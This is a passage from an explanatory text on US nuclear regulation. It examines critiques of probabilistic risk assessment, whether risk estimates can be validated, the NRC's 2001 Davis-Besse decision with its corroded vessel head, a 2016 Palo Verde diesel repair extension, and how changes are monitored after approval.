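In August 2000, two years after the guide came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called for the NRC to stop cutting safety margins until the probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) were fixed. The group's report, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), identified six unrealistic assumptions. The NRC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, met with the group and responded in a letter to the NRC chairman titled *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"*.

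| Assumption | Lochbaum's evidence | The committee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The plant meets every requirement | Licensees reported 1,473 violations in 1997 | The count means little without the effect on safety |
| The design has no errors | Licensees reported 3,540 design errors from 1985 to 1994 | About 8% of design-basis violations in 1990, and 1% in 1998, had some safety significance |
| Equipment does not age | In 1986 an eroded pipe burst at a Virginia plant and killed four workers | Inspections keep failure rates in line with those in PRAs |
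| The reactor vessel never fails | Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts closed in 1992 after its vessel became brittle | Analysts do consider this, and the frequency is well below 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
| Workers rarely make serious mistakes | Human performance accounted for over 90% of the importance of 20 real events, but only 5–8% of risk in PRAs | Some early studies were very optimistic, but NRC reviewers caught them |
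| Only damage to the core matters | An accident in a spent fuel pool could kill tens of thousands | Analysts should study the pools too, but can use PRA for other problems meanwhile |

The committee was right that a raw count of violations shows little. The comparison on human error is also weaker than it looks, because something had gone wrong in each of the 20 events, and mistakes should be common in such cases.

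But the committee's answer on design errors is incomplete, because its percentages cover only errors that had been found, and a PRA is wrong because of errors nobody has found yet. In January 1999, the NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, told the agency's chairman that risk assessments did not deal with design failures, and called this "a recognized weakness."

Lochbaum also showed that similar plants had very different risk estimates. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were built from the same blueprints, but a flood in the same electrical room was supposedly ten times as likely to damage the core at Callaway. For a small pipe break, the estimates differed by a factor of 20. At Indian Point in New York, Unit 3's total CDF was 27% higher than neighboring Unit 2's.

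The Tennessee Valley Authority first calculated one core-damage accident every 3,030 years for its new Watts Bar plant, compared with one every 26,525 years for the similar but older Sequoyah. It then revised Watts Bar's figure to one every 12,500 years, a CDF of 8 × 10⁻⁵. Lochbaum thought the utility had adjusted its assumptions until the result fell below 10⁻⁴.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied that similar plants often differ in their supporting systems, procedures and management. Its example was St. Lucie in Florida, which was not one of Lochbaum's cases. The committee conceded that the choice of analysts and methods also affected the results, but it expected standards to reduce this problem. The owner of Indian Point 3 had said that different methods made its study hard to compare with Unit 2's.

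The committee also wrote, "Are there deficient PRAs out there? Yes." It thought the NRC was very unlikely to use them in risk-informed decisions, since the staff examine a PRA more closely when a decision depends more heavily on it. It agreed with Lochbaum that the NRC should make PRAs easier for the public to see. He had relied on outdated summaries because the newer studies were not public.

One of Lochbaum's tests compared a prediction with experience. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to stop the reaction. One owner had calculated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. The 35 boiling water reactors each tested the system every one to three months, so at that rate there should have been one failure across the fleet every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC files found three reports of a disabled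 system between December 1996 and August 1998. In one of them, at Big Rock Point in Michigan, the system had not worked for at least 13 years.

This suggests the estimate was much too optimistic, but it doesn't show exactly how far off it was. Lochbaum applied one company's figure to every plant, and a licensee must report equipment as inoperable when it misses a requirement, even if it might have worked in an accident. The Big Rock Point case is harder to dismiss, because years of tests evidently failed to detect the problem.

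### What happens when two analysts study the same event

Standards and peer review mostly came after this dispute, so the comparisons of similar plants don't show how consistent PRAs are today. A better check is to compare each licensee's model with the simpler risk model, called a SPAR model, that the NRC maintains for each plant. NRC staff reported to the commissioners that the CDFs from the SPAR models differed from the licensees' by no more than 15 to 20 percent.

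That is close agreement, but the two models use similar methods to describe the same plant, so both could be wrong in the same way. Their estimates also agree much less for individual problems. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Then and Now*, looked at ten violations since 2000 that the NRC had rated yellow or red, its two most serious categories. The industry's estimates of the added risk averaged 12.7% of the NRC's. The closest match was for a 2005 violation at Palo Verde in Arizona, where the industry's figure was half the NRC's.

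He made the same comparison for the ten most significant events of 1969 to 1979, got an average of 11.8%, and concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed in decades. But that average includes the Three Mile Island accident, which both sides put at 100% because the core did melt. The other nine events average about 2%, so the gap shrank from a factor of about 50 to a factor of about 8.

A factor of 8 is still almost enough to move a change across a whole region. It probably exaggerates the usual disagreement, because Lochbaum chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favors cases where the NRC's estimate was high. Licensees also have a strong reason to argue for a low figure once they face a bad rating, and they have the same reason when they request a change.

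### Comparing predictions with accidents and near misses

The most direct test of a PRA would be to compare its estimate with the number of accidents. Rasmussen's 1975 study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. US plants ran for roughly 400 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979 and had one such accident, at Three Mile Island. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in that period was about 2%. This is evidence that the early plants were more dangerous than the study indicated, but it depends on a single event.

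US plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. That would be almost impossible at a frequency of one accident per 400 reactor-years, so either the risk has fallen or Three Mile Island was partly bad luck. But we can't tell from this record whether today's PRAs are accurate. The chance of no accidents in 4,000 reactor-years is 89% if the average CDF is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and 67% if it is 10⁻⁴. Both are consistent with what happened, although a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ would be at the limit on total CDF and one with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would be well below it.

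The worldwide record looks worse. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. But Chernobyl's design was very different from that of US reactors, and one tsunami caused all three losses at Fukushima, so the worldwide record is also weak evidence about any particular US plant.

Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide more data. Since 1979 the NRC has studied them in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A precursor is an event that could have ended in core damage if more had gone wrong. For each one, analysts calculate the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. In the event tree from the first section, core damage follows 14% of the time if the grid and both diesels fail. Such an event would count as 0.14 of an accident even if the crew saved the core.

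For the first study, published in 1982, analysts screened 19,400 reports from licensees and identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), they calculated the frequencies from those years of operation, and the failure probabilities from observed failures and the estimated number of times the equipment had to work. The study was therefore partly independent of the plants' own PRAs. The Browns Ferry fire ranked second, after Three Mile Island, but the industry estimated the fire's risk at less than 1% of the NRC's figure.

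Adding up precursors gives an estimate of CDF, but it can count the same risk twice. In the earlier example, 1,000 grid failures should cause 0.7 core-damage accidents. Both diesels fail in about five of them, and each of those five has a 0.14 chance of core damage, which already accounts for the 0.7. If analysts also count the other 995 events because the diesels might have failed, each adds 0.0007 and the total roughly doubles. A precursor estimate twice as high as a PRA's may therefore not mean that the PRA is wrong.

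The later results are also less independent, because the NRC now uses its SPAR models to calculate the chance of core damage. Precursors can still show that initiating events or equipment failures happen more often than analysts expected, but they are a poor test of the rest of the model, including anything that both the NRC and the licensee have left out.

### When errors cancel

Defenders of the guide also answer doubts about PRA by arguing that a licensee mainly has to estimate the change in risk, so an error that shifts the risk estimates before and after a plant change by the same amount cancels out. The NRC says more cautiously that if the plant change affects only part of the model, fewer modeling issues should matter for the change in risk than for the total risk.

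Whether an error cancels depends on where it is in the model. The next table uses the first example plant, where longer diesel repairs raise the chance of having no diesel from 0.5% to 0.6%. The plant also has a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ from an earthquake in which the diesels make no difference.

| What the analysts got wrong | True CDF before the change | True ΔCDF |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 × 10⁻⁵ |
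| The earthquake risk is three times higher | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The grid fails three times as often | 10.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Longer repairs have three times the effect on the diesels | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ |

The error about the earthquake cancels out of ΔCDF, but the error about the grid remains because ΔCDF is proportional to how often the plant needs its diesels. In the last row, the analysts' estimate of the plant's total risk is exactly right, but their estimate of the change is wrong by a factor of three, which puts it in Region I instead of Region II.

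The last kind of error is a particular danger when a licensee asks to test equipment less often. Lochbaum mentions that the NRC let the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Suppose a valve like these is out of order 0.1% of the time with two-year tests. If it is equally likely to fail at any age, ten-year tests raise this to 0.5%. If it wears out, so that its failure rate grows steadily after each test and repair, they raise it to 2.5%. Two analysts who agree on the 0.1% could therefore estimate increases that differ by a factor of six. Most PRAs at the time used constant failure rates, as in the first case.

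An error also fails to cancel when the change affects something not included in the model, as with the backup feedwater system described earlier. The calculated change in risk is then zero, however large the real effect.

So the reply works for a narrow change to well-understood equipment, where the doubtful parts of the PRA lie elsewhere, but not as a general defense. Estimates of total CDF from the SPAR models and the licensees' PRAs agreed within 20 percent, but the two sides' estimates of the risk added by serious violations differed by a factor of 8. Those violations were not typical, but they show that an increase can be harder to estimate than a total. A Region II request also depends on the total, so errors in the rest of the PRA still matter there.

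### The 2026 draft guidance and alternatives to PRA

The NRC is now preparing to review risk assessments that are not full PRAs. On August 21, 2026, it announced in the Federal Register draft guidance for its staff, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026). The guidance would supplement existing documents and cover both PRAs and "other systematic risk evaluations." The NRC had discussed an earlier version at a public meeting on May 28, and it accepted comments on the draft until September 21.

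The need arises largely from Part 53, the newer licensing rules, which let applicants use a PRA, other systematic risk evaluations, or a combination. Part 53 does not define these other evaluations, as Nuclear News' *ANS webinar explores systematic risk evaluations* (2026) points out. William Reckley, a former NRC official who worked on the rules, listed some candidates in slides for the American Nuclear Society:

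- In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace what would follow.
- In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe were too high, too low or reversed.
- In a layers of protection analysis, engineers make a rough estimate of how often all the barriers against one accident would fail.
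- In a bounding analysis, they show that even the worst accident they consider credible would have tolerable consequences.

The first two are good at finding problems but don't produce a CDF, so a licensee could not use them alone to place a change in one of the guide's regions. The third gives a frequency, but that frequency can be far too low if the layers share a cause of failure.

A bounding analysis avoids much of the difficulty of estimating rare frequencies. NRC staff drafted a version for Part 53 in which an applicant could skip the PRA if the bounding accident exposed people off-site to no more than 2.5 rem in the first year. That is about four times the average American's yearly dose from all sources. The staff removed this option from the final rule. The approach suits small reactors with little radioactive material, but not today's large plants, whose worst accidents are acceptable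 only because they are unlikely.

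## Deciding when the five principles conflict

The NRC expects a change to meet all five principles, and a PRA, however good, settles only Principle 4. A change should fail if it removes a layer of defense or if its ΔCDF is too large, even if it meets the other four principles. According to the NRC, no single analysis is enough. The licensee doesn't have to combine its evidence formally, but it has to document each part clearly.

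The guide has no formula for weighing the principles and no instructions for handling a change that easily meets four of them but narrowly misses the fifth. On a strict reading, missing one principle is enough to reject the request. But reviewers have to decide what counts as "sufficient" margin or a "significant" loss of defense in depth, so a conflict between principles usually becomes an argument about whether the change meets one of them.

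If the NRC used a formula that gave points for low risk and for defense in depth, a licensee with a small enough increase in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) could score well enough to operate without a containment. Relying on judgment avoids this, but two reviewers can reach opposite decisions on the same facts, and an outsider can't easily tell which of them applied the guide correctly.

### How the NRC reaches a decision

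How much the risk estimate counts depends on the request. NRC staff review the risk results less thoroughly for a narrow change, but they generally want numerical results for one that affects many components. A licensee can also support its case with general lessons from other plants. For example, if it wants to test certain valves less often, it can show that similar plants found the same valves unimportant to risk.

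Each request gets a technical review and a management review. The technical reviewers judge whether the risk analysis is acceptable, while the managers also consider things that a PRA can't evaluate. Both look harder as the estimates approach a limit. Besides the information described in the section on risk limits, such as the main contributors to the risk and the benefit of the change, a licensee whose estimate is close to a limit or slightly over it should address:

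- whether the plant's CDF and LERF are rising or falling
- whether the change makes the plant more complicated to run, adds to the operators' workload or affects safety practices generally
- the plant's location, performance indicators and past events, and any Level 3 PRA results
- whether the licensee could practically reduce total CDF or LERF, if either seems to be above its limit
- how it treated uncertainty

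A licensee that lacks confidence in its analysis can request a smaller change, so the decision doesn't have to be a plain yes or no. When licensees sort equipment by importance, they generally treat a component as important unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. Licensees with risk-informed repair times must check what else is out of service before they voluntarily start a repair.

### The Davis-Besse decision of November 2001

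In fall 2001 the NRC used the five principles to decide whether to shut down a reactor that probably had cracked parts, although it had not written them for that kind of decision. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The reactor was Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio, owned by FirstEnergy. Its reactor vessel has a steel lid, called the vessel head, that is 18 feet across and more than 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid and hold the mechanisms that move the control rods. In 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracks running around some nozzles, with a few cracks reaching almost halfway. If such a crack goes far enough, the pressure in the vessel can blow the nozzle out, and cooling water escapes through the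 hole.

On August 3 the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection requires a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refueling outage at the end of March 2002.

There were good reasons to expect cracks at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three had cracks running around the nozzles. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a July 2002 report in which critics of the NRC drew on the agency's internal records, FirstEnergy had examined 94% of the nozzles in 1996, 72% in 1998 and 65% in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, which is present in the reactor's cooling water, hid the rest. Four nozzles at the top of the head had never been examined. A FirstEnergy manager conceded that there were probably cracks and leaks.

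Any leak through the wall of the reactor's cooling system would have violated the technical specifications. But nobody had seen one, and the only way to look was to shut down. GAO concluded that by demanding direct proof of a leak, the NRC had left itself unable to order the shutdown needed to get that proof. The commissioners rejected a similar finding by the agency's inspector general. They replied that an order based on a violation would have needed proof of one, but that the staff had planned to base the order on a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe (NRC, 2003).

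According to GAO, the NRC had no specific guidance for that kind of shutdown order, so the staff turned to Regulatory Guide 1.174. They justified this by treating Davis-Besse as a special circumstance, in which new information had shown that a known hazard was much more likely. The NRC later disputed that it lacked guidance, arguing that its rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones.

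The guide was poorly suited to the Davis-Besse case. Normally a licensee wants a change, and the plant operates under the old requirements until the licensee has justified it. Davis-Besse, however, would keep operating with possibly cracked nozzles unless the NRC acted. In theory FirstEnergy still had the burden of proof, but any delay or doubt worked in its favor.

In mid-September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first principle. By November they had drafted an order to shut the plant down by December 31. In a letter to FirstEnergy, apparently also a draft, the NRC called running a highly susceptible plant past that date without an inspection "unacceptable."

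FirstEnergy met the staff on November 28 and made an offer in writing two days later. The NRC's executive director, Travers, in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, reported its terms to the commissioners:

- shut down by February 16, 2002, about six weeks earlier than planned
- inspect every nozzle during the shutdown
- lower the temperature of the water leaving the reactor from 605 °F to 598 °F
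- keep maintenance and testing of backup safety systems to a minimum until then
- give staff more training and dedicate personnel to reduce human error

The NRC accepted on December 4 and dropped the order.

### What the concessions were worth

FirstEnergy claimed that the last three measures would each cut the chance of core damage after a nozzle failure by 16 or 17%. The emails quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* make this hard to believe. An NRC engineer calculated that the lower temperature would reduce crack growth over two months by less than 2 degrees of the nozzle's circumference. An NRC official interviewed by GAO called the measures "window dressing."

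The dedicated operator was supposed to be the most valuable measure. After a nozzle failure, the emergency pumps would draw water from an outdoor tank. Before the tank ran dry, someone had to switch the pumps to the water collecting at the bottom of the containment. Failures at this stage accounted for 80% of the core-damage risk in FirstEnergy's risk studies. The NRC thought it had been promised an operator with no other job. Its inspectors at the plant found that FirstEnergy would brief an unlicensed operator each day, and that this operator would still have other duties.

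An NRC risk analyst pointed out that the whole control room already concentrated on the switch when it happened. He wrote, "I can't imagine that this would result in a significant increase in safety." The commissioners later acknowledged the misunderstanding, but said the staff had cleared it up quickly and that it had not affected their risk assessment.

The earlier shutdown date was a more substantial concession because it cut the extra running time from 90 days to 47, reducing the added risk by almost half.

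### Three answers to the same five questions

The NRC's view of the principles changed over time. The first column of this table comes from GAO, the second from a staff slide quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, and the third from the agency's reply to GAO, which summarized its written evaluation (NRC, 2004).

| Principle | Staff in mid-September 2001 | Staff slide of November 30, 2001 | Evaluation of December 2002 |
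|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulations | Met | Probably not met, if someone inspected the plant today | Met, because past inspections followed the engineering code |
| 2. Defense in depth | Not met | One of three barriers is probably degraded | Met, because all three barriers were intact |
| 3. Safety margins | Not met | Probably reduced | Met, because even the largest cracks seen at similar plants were far from failure |
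| 4. Small risk increase | Not met | ΔCDF between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year | Met |
| 5. Monitoring | Not met | Impossible until the inspection | Not addressed |

The NRC told GAO that the fifth principle was irrelevant to a decision covering only six weeks. That argument is weak, because if a nozzle was already badly cracked, nobody would notice it getting worse during six weeks without monitoring.

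Reduced margins can still be sufficient, so the critics go slightly too far in reading the slide as an admission that the plant failed four of the five principles. But GAO confirmed from briefing slides of November 29 and 30 that the staff thought the plant probably did not meet the first principle and did not meet the fifth. A strict reading of the guide should have led to a shutdown.

GAO found no record of how the staff got from the slide to the approval. NRC rules required one, but the agency wrote its evaluation a year after the decision. The commissioners accepted this criticism. The delay also makes the evaluation poor evidence of what the staff thought at the time. It describes all three barriers as intact, although by then the NRC knew that one of them had nearly failed. The evaluation is presumably meant to describe what the staff knew in November 2001, but the slide shows that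 they already had doubts about a barrier then.

The commissioners also stressed that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until February 16. But GAO reported that some staff were still worried, although none told managers that the cracks were likely to be big enough to eject a nozzle. One official told GAO that he had favored the order because the data could not show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough.

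Both accounts could be true if the managers had considered only the likelihood of one accident. The guide's principles also cover the protection left if that judgment is wrong. An engineer can believe that no nozzle will fail in the next seven weeks and also believe that the plant has lost margin, probably violates its license and can't be monitored.

The inspector general offered another explanation, that the NRC largely wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners denied this, and GAO found no records that settled the matter.

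### Was the risk increase in Region I or Region II?

GAO and the NRC agreed on most of the calculation but disagreed about its last step. The NRC staff estimated that a plant in Davis-Besse's condition would have 0.02 nozzle failures per year, or one every 50 years. FirstEnergy had estimated a 0.0027 probability that such a failure would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents per year.

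GAO compared this number directly with the guide's limits. It is more than five times the Region I boundary of 10⁻⁵, so GAO concluded that the NRC had accepted a risk it would not normally consider.

The NRC objected that 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ was only an intermediate step. That would have been the increase if the plant had run a whole year without an inspection, which nobody proposed. The NRC multiplied it by the fraction of a year that the plant would actually run, and reported an increase of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is in Region II.

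The NRC's multiplication was wrong, though not by enough to matter, because the correct figure is still in Region II. December 31 to February 16 is 47 days, or 0.13 years, and 0.13 × 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ is 7.0 × 10⁻⁶. GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, found that the staff had rounded this down to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which would be about right for five weeks.

The consultants objected to the averaging itself. They compared the NRC to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, leaves the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10. By the same reasoning, the NRC could spread the seven weeks of risk over ten years instead of one, which would put the increase at 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, in Region III. GAO added that it had seen no evidence of the yearly average until February 2004, after it had challenged the estimate. However, the NRC's 2002 evaluation included the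 same calculation, with the result of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ given as the core-damage probability for the seven weeks rather than as a yearly rate.

Averaging over a year makes sense for a condition that comes back every year. In the earlier example, a diesel is out of service for ten extra days each year, so the yearly average is the rate at which the plant's risk accumulates over its life. A one-time condition has no such rate, so averaging it over one year is arbitrary. But GAO's method is harder to defend, because it gives the same result whether the extra risk lasts an hour or a year.

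This table shows what averaging does to the Region I boundary. For a one-time condition, it gives the highest increase in CDF the plant could have while the condition lasts without exceeding a yearly average of 10⁻⁵:

| Length of the condition | Highest increase in CDF while it lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| 47 days | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| 1 week | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
| 1 day | 3.7 × 10⁻³ per year |

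In each row the condition adds the same total probability of core damage, 1 in 100,000. An averaged limit therefore caps the total risk a condition adds, but not how high the plant's risk may be at any moment. To restrict both, the NRC would need a second limit.

The consultants also compared the added probability with other limits that apply to it directly. Davis-Besse's increase of 7 × 10⁻⁶ was 14 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the 1998 version of Regulatory Guide 1.177, but the NRC replied that this limit was only for equipment repair times. Two industry guidelines would have allowed an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the plant considered factors outside the calculation or took steps to manage the risk. The current version of Regulatory Guide 1.177 has a limit of 10⁻⁵ for one-time extensions with effective compensatory measures. Davis-Besse's increase is below that limit, but the plant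 probably would not meet the requirement for effective measures.

### How fragile the estimate was

The NRC had the better of the argument about time, but its estimate of nozzle failures was very shaky. The staff first calculated 0.034 failures per year, about 13 times FirstEnergy's figure, mainly because they gave no credit to the company's inspections. An analyst then lowered it to 0.02. In 2004 the only explanation the NRC could give was that this would "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics." The choice of figure decides the region:

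| Estimate | Nozzle failures per year | Core damage per year at that rate | Probability added in 47 days | Region if averaged over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's | 0.00258 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | III |
| NRC's, as adjusted | 0.02 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ | II |
| NRC's, before adjustment | 0.034 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | I |

The adjustment is questionable under the guide, which calls for a mean. When a range is very wide, a few high values can pull the mean above the 75th percentile, so replacing a 75th-percentile figure with a lower "best estimate" may have put the result further from the mean.

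FirstEnergy calculated its figure without the four central nozzles because it believed they were not susceptible to cracks running around them. The inspection later found that three of the four were cracked through, and that one of those three also had a crack running partway around it.

The staff did no uncertainty analysis. They told the consultants they believed the results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. Even doubling the estimated increase would have put it at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, in Region I. Licensees following the guide should check that a change stays in its region under other reasonable assumptions, and this change would have failed that check.

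The shutdown date mattered in the same way. By the NRC's adjusted estimate, running until March 31 would have added 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is in Region I, while the compromise date brought the increase into Region II. But the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish between the two regions, because the range on the staff's own slide ran from the bottom of Region II to 13 times the Region I boundary.

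It is unclear how much the risk estimate influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of it, while another said he had ignored it. The NRC explained that its fracture specialists had given more weight to the strength left in cracked nozzles. Davis-Besse is therefore not a clear case of officials putting a risk estimate above the other principles, but it does show that they can use one as a substitute for assessing each principle when nobody has to record how each was met.

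### The hole in the vessel head

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. Inspectors found the nozzle cracks that the staff had expected, and none was close to ejecting a nozzle. But on March 7, workers discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple next to one nozzle. Boric acid from the leak had eaten through the full thickness of the steel, leaving only a stainless steel liner to hold in the cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The liner was about 0.2 inches thick there, was not designed to hold pressure, and had bulged and started to crack.

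Estimates of how close the liner came to bursting varied widely. In early 2003, an internal NRC memo cited calculations that it could have held twice the operating pressure and would have lasted at least another year. Later that year, engineers tested two imitation cavities in a spare vessel head. One burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and the other at 2,000, which was below the reactor's operating pressure of 2,185.

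The NRC's risk estimate left out corrosion. It covered only cracks running around a nozzle, but most of the corrosion probably came from leaks through cracks running along its length. Such cracks are unlikely to eject a nozzle, so they added nothing to the calculated risk.

In September 2004 the NRC (2004) released a preliminary estimate from its accident precursor program that Davis-Besse had had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage between February 2001 and February 2002. Only four US events since 1979, including Three Mile Island, had been worse.

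This estimate is more than 800 times the 7 × 10⁻⁶ for the seven extra weeks, but the two are not strictly comparable. This estimate covers a year, while the earlier figure covers 47 days. The precursor analysts also knew about the cavity, and they included two faults that FirstEnergy reported months after the shutdown: debris that could have blocked the emergency water supply, and pumps that the debris could have damaged.

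The difference in time periods doesn't fully explain the gap. If the risk had been spread evenly over the year, the last 47 days would account for about 8 × 10⁻⁴, still over 100 times the earlier estimate. But the risk probably grew with the cavity. The NRC reported that the damaged head raised the risk much more than either of the other faults did alone, so most of the gap seems to exist because the earlier estimate left out the corrosion.

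### Could the NRC have known?

The NRC's main defense was that FirstEnergy had given it wrong information. Licensees must by law give the agency complete and accurate information, and the NRC understood that the company had tried to clean the boric acid off the head during earlier outages. At the six similar plants, leaks had left small amounts of dry crystals, which don't corrode steel. The agency's own review found that FirstEnergy's answers conflicted with information that came out later. With the right information, the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner.

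This defense has some merit. In January 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

But GAO showed that the NRC already had some of the information and could have asked for the rest. An inspector at the plant had been shown a photograph of rust-colored streaks on the head and did not pass it on. In a 1994 internal memo, the NRC had recognized that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head but concluded that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become serious. The staff had also rejected the company's 1998 and 2000 inspections as too poor to count, so they had reason not to assume the head was clean.

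Industry tests published in 1998 had shown that dripping boric acid could corrode hot steel quickly. An NRC official told the consultants that the agency had not considered these data because the industry's research institute had never formally submitted them. The institute explained that the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

The commissioners called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody had expected. Their objection was fair as far as the nozzles were concerned, since the staff had forecast the cracks correctly. The NRC also noted that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same corrosion. The decision did not cause the damage. A stricter reading of the guide would not have prevented it either, and would only have stopped the plant from running for seven more weeks with a hole in its vessel head.

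Even that depends on how fast the cavity grew. In 2007 the NRC learned of a report in which a consultant argued that the cavity could have formed in a few weeks. FirstEnergy's subsidiary had commissioned the report for a dispute with its insurer, and so had a financial interest in the result. FENOC's *Response to Demand for Information* (2007) nevertheless reaffirmed the company's original explanation, in which the damage took much longer. If the consultant was right, much of the cavity may have formed during the extension.

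The commissioners also missed the purpose of the other principles. Nobody on the staff predicted the cavity, but in September they objected that the required inspections did not include removing the insulation above the head to look at all the nozzles. Without that step, the staff could not be sure that the plant had adequate defense in depth and safety margins, or that it was being monitored properly. The staff initially applied Principles 2, 3 and 5 as intended, because these objections would have justified an inspection without anyone having to imagine corrosion.

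### Palo Verde: two months with one diesel

The NRC faced a more ordinary conflict in December 2016, when one of the two emergency diesel generators at Palo Verde Unit 3 in Arizona broke apart during a test. The technical specifications allowed ten days for repairs, far too few to rebuild it. The licensee asked for more time instead of shutting down. The NRC extended the limit to 21 days and then, in January 2017, to 62 days, justifying the second extension on risk grounds. The licensee brought in portable generators as a compensatory measure.

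The invented plant from the section on risk limits, whose figures are not Palo Verde's, shows how such a request can pass. Losing one diesel there raises CDF by 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or by 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year if a temporary generator prevents 80% of the added accidents.

| Probability added by one outage | Without a temporary generator | With a temporary generator | One-time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
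| Core damage, 62 days | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Large early release, 62 days | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

With the temporary generator, the 62-day outage is well within the numerical limits. The plant could run in this condition for about 200 days before it reached the core-damage limit. But few engineers would accept that a plant with only one permanent diesel available for more than half a year still counts as a two-diesel plant. The numerical limits do not define when a temporary condition has become a new and weaker design, so reviewers have to decide that under Principle 2.

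Southern Nuclear's complaint about redundancy during long repairs, described earlier, concerned the same problem. While one diesel is under repair, a grid failure and a fault in the other diesel would leave only the portable equipment. Every diesel repair creates this weakness temporarily, so the dispute is over how long it can acceptably last, and the guide sets no limit in days.

When a diesel generator has been destroyed, rather than taken out of service for a planned repair, whatever broke it might also be present in the second diesel. If the surviving diesel's chance of failure were 15% instead of 5%, the added risk would roughly triple, and the 62-day outage with a temporary generator would add about 9 × 10⁻⁶, just below the limit. Reviewers therefore need to know why the first diesel failed before they rely on the risk estimate.

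Risk analysis was still more reliable here than at Davis-Besse, because everyone knew which equipment was missing and analysts have long records of how often grids and diesels fail. The Davis-Besse staff had only a few months of data on a newly recognized kind of crack. And the main compensatory measure was extra hardware, which strengthens defense in depth as well as lowering the estimated risk. So the approval doesn't show that the risk estimate outweighed Principle 2, although the extension would have been hard to justify without the estimate.

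The absence of an accident does not show that the NRC was right either. Even if the extension added 100 times the estimated 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance of core damage, there was still a 99.97% chance that the added risk would cause no accident.

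## Monitoring a change after it is approved

Any risk estimate includes a forecast, such as how many more days a year a diesel generator will be under repair or how often a valve will stick if mechanics test it less. Under Principle 5, the licensee checks the forecast against what happens after the change. It plans the monitoring in Element 3, before it submits the request, so reviewers can judge the plan along with the change.

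### What the plan has to do

The NRC's main concern in Element 3 is a change that affects a large class of equipment. If a licensee reduces maintenance on every motor-operated valve and the valves wear unexpectedly, they could fail in many systems, perhaps from a common cause. The plan should therefore track any equipment whose decline could undermine the analysis, even if the licensee does not classify it as safety equipment.

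For the 14-day diesel repairs at the second example plant, the licensee might track these things:

| What the analysis assumed | What the licensee tracks |
|---|---|
| Ten extra days of diesel repairs a year | The days each diesel is actually out of service |
| The remaining diesel fails 5% of the time | Failures in tests and in real grid failures |
| The temporary generator prevents 80% of the added accidents | The generator's own tests, and whether it was connected during every repair |

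The monitoring effort should match each item's importance to safety. The licensee needs the results soon enough to correct a decline in performance before it threatens the plant. If equipment performs worse than expected or has a serious failure, the licensee must find the cause and decide whether other equipment could fail the same way. For example, if a valve failed because someone ran it dry, similar valves elsewhere in the plant may have the same problem.

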